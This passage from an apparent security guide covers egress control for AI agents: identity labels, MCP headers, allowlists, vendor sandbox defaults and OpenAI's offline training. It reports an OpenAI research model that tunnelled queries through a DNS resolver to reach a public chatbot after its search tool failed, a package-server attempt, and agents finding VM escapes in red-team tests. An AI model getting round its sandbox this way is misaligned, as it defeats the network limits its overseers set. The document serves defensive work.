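Several proposals would have agents identify themselves, so defenders need not guess from timing and packet sizes. Sohail suggests putting a label in ALPN, the field of the TLS handshake where a program lists the protocols it can use. A gateway could then recognise agent traffic and apply special rules without decrypting it. Existing tools could use the label quickly, since the network monitor Zeek, for example, already records this field. Zeek's documentation shows entries for Apple's notification service and for gRPC, a system that programs use to call each other.

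The connecting program fills in the field itself, so any malware could send the same label. Clues in the handshake are no more reliable. In Sohail's test, the handshake identified the sender as a Python program with no known link to malware, but an intruder's script built on the same Python library would probably produce the same fingerprint.

Since July 2026, MCP has required every request to carry a header that names the type of operation and, for a tool call, another that names the tool. The Agentic AI Foundation promotes these headers as a way to route requests and enforce policy without reading the message body. For example, a gateway could let an agent search a database but refuse its requests to delete records. The headers travel inside the encrypted connection, so the gateway still has to decrypt the traffic to read them.

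A header can also be false. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Standardization*, which proposed the headers, gives the example of a client that misstates an operation to get around a security policy. The receiving server must therefore reject any request whose headers do not match its body. This check protects the server from a malicious client, but it does not protect a company whose agent connects to an attacker's server. In one of Sohail's scenarios, an attacker lists a malicious tool in a public registry. The attacker could run that tool's server without the check, so a header could name a weather lookup while the body contained stolen files.

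The company's gateway can close this gap by comparing the header with the body, but this loses some of the speed the headers were meant to provide. The proposal also forbids gateways and servers from relying on header values for security decisions without checking them independently.

A digital signature is harder to forge than a name. Dhir noted that many major agents already sign their requests, and asked the HTTP working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, to consider a standard way for agents to identify themselves. Agreement may take a while, because there are many competing proposals for agent protocols. According to a draft circulated at the IETF in spring 2026, which lists them, the first formal meeting to coordinate them, in March, had not yet led to a working group.

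| Label | Readable without decryption? | Can malware copy it? | Does it expose a hijacked agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the TLS handshake | Yes | Yes | No |
| MCP headers | No | Yes | Only if the agent calls a tool it should not use |
| Signed web request | No | Only with access to the key | No |

Prompt injection changes what an agent does but leaves its name, software and signing key intact, so a hijacked agent can misuse all three. A valid signature on a request that carries stolen data proves only which agent sent it. Responders can use that information to investigate and to cancel the agent's credentials.

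Whether a label helps or harms security depends on how the security team uses it. If the team safelists labelled traffic to reduce false alarms, malware can copy the label to evade detection, which is worse than having no label. If the team instead routes labelled traffic through a gateway that decrypts it and checks each tool call, an intruder gains nothing by copying the label. Leaving the label off would not help the intruder either if the server allows only labelled connections out.

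A defender who controls the machine can also identify agents without their cooperation. *Detecting Shadow AI* suggests alerting when a program looks up the address of a language-model service and then starts a command shell, a sequence typical of an agent. The alert uses the machine's own records of processes and lookups, so a false label in the traffic does not affect it. It misses agents inside virtual machines or containers unless the defender also installs a sensor there.

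## Can AI services work with most of the internet blocked?

Default deny leaves fewer connections to judge, which makes malicious traffic easier to find. Its practical drawback is that some AI workloads contact so many destinations that a strict allowlist would break them, though others plainly do not.

### Four workloads compared

| Workload | What it contacts while running | Is a short allowlist realistic? |
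|---|---|---|
| Model server | Internal storage and monitoring | Yes, often with no outside destination |
| Data-processing worker | Storage, perhaps a model API | Yes, unless the data contains links to follow |
| Coding agent | A model API, a code host, package registries | Only if packages come from an internal mirror or arrive before the agent starts |
| Research agent | Any site that may hold an answer | No |

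A model server loads its files from internal storage and then answers requests from other machines. In the CNCF trial, the model ran in the same cluster as the agent, so the allowlist needed no entry for a model provider. The main obstacle is software that downloads models or packages when it starts, because the operator has to build those files into the server's image beforehand.

A data-processing worker can also work with very little network access. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* recommends that any service which processes strangers' files should be able to reach only an absolute minimum of hosts, inside or outside the network. For storage, AWS publishes an endpoint rule that blocks access to every bucket outside the customer's organisation. The operator doesn't have to update a list whenever somebody creates a bucket, and needs exceptions only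 for partners' buckets.

Some datasets contain web addresses instead of the images or text themselves. A worker that follows those links needs access to much of the web, so it makes sense to move the downloading to a separate machine that holds no credentials.

Coding agents need more destinations. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists 71 domains in an optional preset for its coding agent, Codex, and says that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error". The preset is long partly because it serves every customer, whereas a project written only in Python would use a handful of those domains.

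Nobody can write the list of allowed sites for a research agent in advance, and a boundary that makes the agent's task impossible can create another risk. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the model's search tool returned nothing useful and that it could not reach search engines directly. The model then found that the environment's DNS resolver forwarded lookups to the internet, and it used those lookups to question a public chatbot.

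The May 8 attempt on OpenAI's package server also began with a task that needed files the agent could not reach. Two cases from one company don't show how often this happens, but they are a good reason to check that an agent can finish its task with the permitted resources, and to give it a way to stop and report when it can't.

### What coding agents permit by default

The major coding agents have very different default network settings. In Codex's cloud version, a setup phase installs software with full internet access, and the agent then works offline unless the customer allows access. When Codex runs on a user's own computer, its commands have no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

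Anthropic gives cloud sessions of Claude Code an allowlist that includes the common package registries. On a user's own computer, Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on. GitHub's Copilot coding agent has a firewall and a recommended allowlist, both on by default, but GitHub says the firewall "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution".

As of April 2026, Cursor's *Security & Network* states that its cloud agents have open internet access by default. Docker's *Policies* describes sandboxes that block outbound web traffic unless a rule permits it, with a "Balanced" preset that allows common development services.

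| Product | Default for the agent's commands | What the default list permits |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, cloud | Offline after setup | Nothing |
| Codex, local | Offline | Nothing without approval |
| Claude Code, cloud | Allowlist | More than 130 entries |
| Claude Code, local | No sandbox | No list until the sandbox is on, then an empty one |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Allowlist | Package and container registries, certificate authorities, browser downloads |
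| Cursor cloud agents | Open | Everything |
| Docker sandboxes | Allowlist | Depends on the preset |

A long default allowlist can undo much of the benefit. Claude Code's cloud list has wildcard entries for whole cloud platforms, where anyone can rent storage. Cursor warns customers against a narrower wildcard, covering all storage buckets in one Amazon region, because it "creates an exfiltration path for a prompt-injected agent". Anthropic also sends the traffic through a proxy that screens for malicious requests, but it does not say that the proxy checks who owns a bucket. Customers with confidential code can clear one checkbox to remove the default list and then name the hosts they need individually.

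Some traffic also bypasses the list. Copilot's firewall does not cover MCP servers or the customer's setup steps. In Claude Code's local sandbox, the list applies to shell commands but not to the built-in tool that fetches web pages. *Egress Control for AI Agents*, a practitioner's guide, recommends a separate and much narrower list for each tool server, because tool servers make their own connections, which limits on the agent's process do not cover.

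The default restrictions may not stay in place, either. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) introduced central control over the firewall, but each repository keeps its own setting until an administrator intervenes. In Cursor, a user's own setting overrides the team's default unless an administrator on the enterprise plan locks it. None of these vendors' documents gives the share of customers who keep the restrictions on, and AWS gives no figure for how often teams leave outbound traffic open.

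Official guidance on agents supports restriction in general terms. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that catalogues software risks, includes hijacked goals and unexpected code execution in its top ten threats to AI agents. AWS cites both threats to argue that agents need the same allowlists and DNS filtering as ordinary servers. It suggests adding controls in stages, starting with DNS filtering and threat detection, then storage rules and a central firewall, and finally automatic updates to the rules.

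### Building an allowlist and keeping it short

*Egress Control for AI Agents*, like Schiffer at Akamai, recommends drafting the allowlist from observed traffic, with the proxy set to record requests without blocking them. A list written from memory tends to permit too much and still omit something the software needs. The CNCF contributor also wrote rules from recorded requests.

A recording can miss infrequent connections. If a job contacts a server once every 30 days, a 14-day recording has a 47 percent chance of capturing that contact. The operator therefore has to record for longer or check the scheduled jobs for destinations the recording missed.

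The operator can keep an intruder's connections off the list by recording the connections a freshly built copy of the workload makes while processing known test files, then comparing them with those in production. Any destination that appears only in production needs an explanation. Like first-contact alerts, this comparison would have missed the control program at Hugging Face, unless the reviewer noticed that workers that normally read datasets were uploading to one.

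The review is easier to repeat if each entry records why it exists. An entry for the document worker described earlier might look like this:

```
destination   the model provider's API
workload      document worker, through the proxy
permits       requests to run the model
reason        summarises uploaded documents
owner         document-processing team
last used     2026-12-04
review by     2027-03-04
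```

*Egress Control for AI Agents* suggests keeping the list in version control beside the agent's code, so that a new destination gets the same review as any other change. The reviewer can ask for a narrower entry. For example, Copilot's list accepts a web address with a path, which can limit access to one project on a host. A bare domain name also permits all its subdomains.

Some programs will fail when the operator starts enforcing the list, even though their destinations are on it. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a program could not reach a permitted service because it ignored the proxy settings. Anthropic says most database drivers have the same problem in Claude Code's local sandbox. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* for its OpenShell sandbox lists Claude Code as working immediately, while Codex cannot contact its own model until someone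 writes a new policy.

Clear error reports shorten this period. Copilot adds a warning to the proposed code change, naming the blocked address and the command that tried to contact it. OpenAI (2026) explained in May that its network policy for staff using Codex allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The company uses logs of requests that were blocked or required approval to find where the policy needs adjustment.

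The security team has to read those logs too. Kaspersky notes that Hugging Face's defences blocked many of the agents' early requests over several days, but nobody reacted. An operator who treats every blocked request as a compatibility problem could add the intruder's destination to the allowlist.

Temporary exceptions easily become permanent. If a Claude Code user approves a new domain in the local sandbox, the permission lasts for the session. If the user chooses not to be asked again, the permission carries over to future sessions, and in some managed installations it applies to every project on that computer. Anthropic uses a safer method in its automatic mode, where a second model reviews the domains that a command requests and any approval ends when the command does.

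An expiry date serves the same purpose for a server's list. The operator can find stale entries by comparing the list with recent traffic, then ask the owner about any that have gone unused for, say, 90 days. Deleting those entries automatically would break a job that runs once a year, and could block a backup service that the workload contacts only in an emergency.

### Designs between open and closed

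Codex's two phases suit coding tasks whose dependencies the developer knows beforehand. The agent can't install another package halfway through, so if it needs an unexpected one, the developer has to change the setup and start again. OpenAI removes the customer's secrets before the agent starts, but the setup phase has both the secrets and full internet access. A malicious package that runs code during installation could steal them before the offline phase begins.

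In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the setup script follows the same network rules as the rest of the session, so package installation fails if the customer blocks all access. Anthropic saves a copy of the disk after setup, and later sessions can start from it.

**Package mirrors** let an agent install software while it works. In *What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment*, Willison found in January 2026 that ChatGPT's code environment blocked general outbound requests but let package managers use selected internal registry proxies. A mirror that someone fills in advance, like the one in the worked policy, is stricter, but developers have to wait for someone to approve new packages, including security fixes.

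OpenAI separates web reading from command execution in Codex. Commands run offline, while the search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains. The index misses recent changes, pages behind a login and sites that require interaction. Prompt injection is still possible because a stored page can contain planted text, and OpenAI tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

An operator who needs live web pages can use two agents. One reads the web without access to confidential data, and the other works with that data but has no route to the open internet. Malicious text planted in a web page may still reach the second agent and mislead it, but that agent has far fewer ways to send anything out. This setup is less convenient because the first agent cannot use confidential details to choose its searches. If the second agent can send it search requests, confidential data could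 leak through them, so the operator has to restrict what they may contain.

Kaspersky proposes an easier option for companies that find default deny too difficult. All machines use the company's DNS server, which refuses to resolve the names of public services that intruders often abuse for C2 or exfiltration. This needs one shared blocklist instead of a separate allowlist for each workload.

Kaspersky's option doesn't protect against services that nobody has listed, and a company can't block a service that its own staff need. It would not have stopped the control program that called Hugging Face's own platform. The September incident at OpenAI also shows that a central resolver can become a route out of the network. Afterwards, OpenAI limited lookups to approved domains and record types, which is much closer to default deny. For a company that now permits everything, Kaspersky's option is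 a reasonable first month's work, and the DNS logs it produces can help build proper allowlists.

### OpenAI's offline copy of the web

Training an agent to browse without access to live websites is the hardest test of the objection that blocking most of the internet is impractical. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it was doing this for its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a training system with "no live internet access", in which network barriers surround the whole cluster.

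OpenAI trains its frontier models in what it calls an offline world of indexed and stored web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the models still have browsers and tools for operating applications. OpenAI says that training and most evaluation do not require the live internet. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that the company also concedes that live access is useful for teaching web skills. OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until its safeguards justify wider access.

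OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Staff reviewed workloads one by one, and a significant number were still on hold. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI said in September that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many different tools and resources.

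Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, questioned whether complete physical separation would be worthwhile. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* recounts that he told Fortune research teams would have to work at the data centres. OpenAI avoided that requirement by keeping some outside connections for running and monitoring its experiments.

Those few connections still needed a lot of work. After July, OpenAI kept a short list of services for metrics, logging and authentication, then had AI agents look for weaknesses. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The wider testing effort used hundreds of billions of tokens (the units of text that a model processes), TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet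 access during training of advanced AI models* reports.

According to OpenAI's summary of the results, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found ways out of virtual machines but no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding their activity from the monitors. They may still have found routes that were harder to use or that the monitors would have detected. OpenAI nevertheless resumed frontier training under these restrictions on October 1, so even browsing agents can do much of their training offline. A company that only wants to isolate a model server has a much easier task.

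### What TLS inspection costs

Several of these designs need a gateway that reads requests. The gateway must do this to enforce a rule about a web address's path, or OpenAI's option to limit Codex to requests that normally retrieve information. Claude Code's cloud sessions also need such a gateway, because a proxy outside the virtual machine adds the customer's API keys, as in the worked policy.

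Privacy is usually less of a concern for an AI workload than for an employee's browser, because the traffic comes from a machine. But an agent's requests can contain prompts, customer records and retrieved documents. *Egress Control for AI Agents* warns that logging full requests would copy this data into a system that often has weaker access controls than the original. The guide recommends storing the destination, the decision, the size and a hash (a short fingerprint of the content). The gateway would keep a full request only if it blocked that request or if someone had turned on fuller logging for an investigation.

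Some software stops working when a gateway changes a request. CodeRabbit's code-review tool normally sends its key when it opens a connection and again inside that connection, where some proxies cannot replace the placeholder with the real key. The company had to add a setting for customers with such proxies. Requests to AWS carry a signature based on the secret key and the request's contents, so a proxy that substitutes the real key must also sign the request again. Claude Code's local proxy can do this for many requests, but not for streaming uploads or URLs signed in advance.

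Inspection also makes the gateway harder to secure, because the gateway has to decrypt, unpack and interpret data that an intruder may have written. OpenAI's tests found a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression format, that affected Envoy, a widely used proxy. A proxy that only forwards encrypted data avoids this kind of flaw because it never unpacks the contents.

For these reasons, Claude Code's local proxy doesn't decrypt traffic unless the user turns on an experimental setting. Most workloads can also leave traffic encrypted by default. The document worker, for example, needs inspection only for traffic to its model API. If the operator decrypts nothing else, the gateway handles fewer secrets in plain text and breaks fewer programs.
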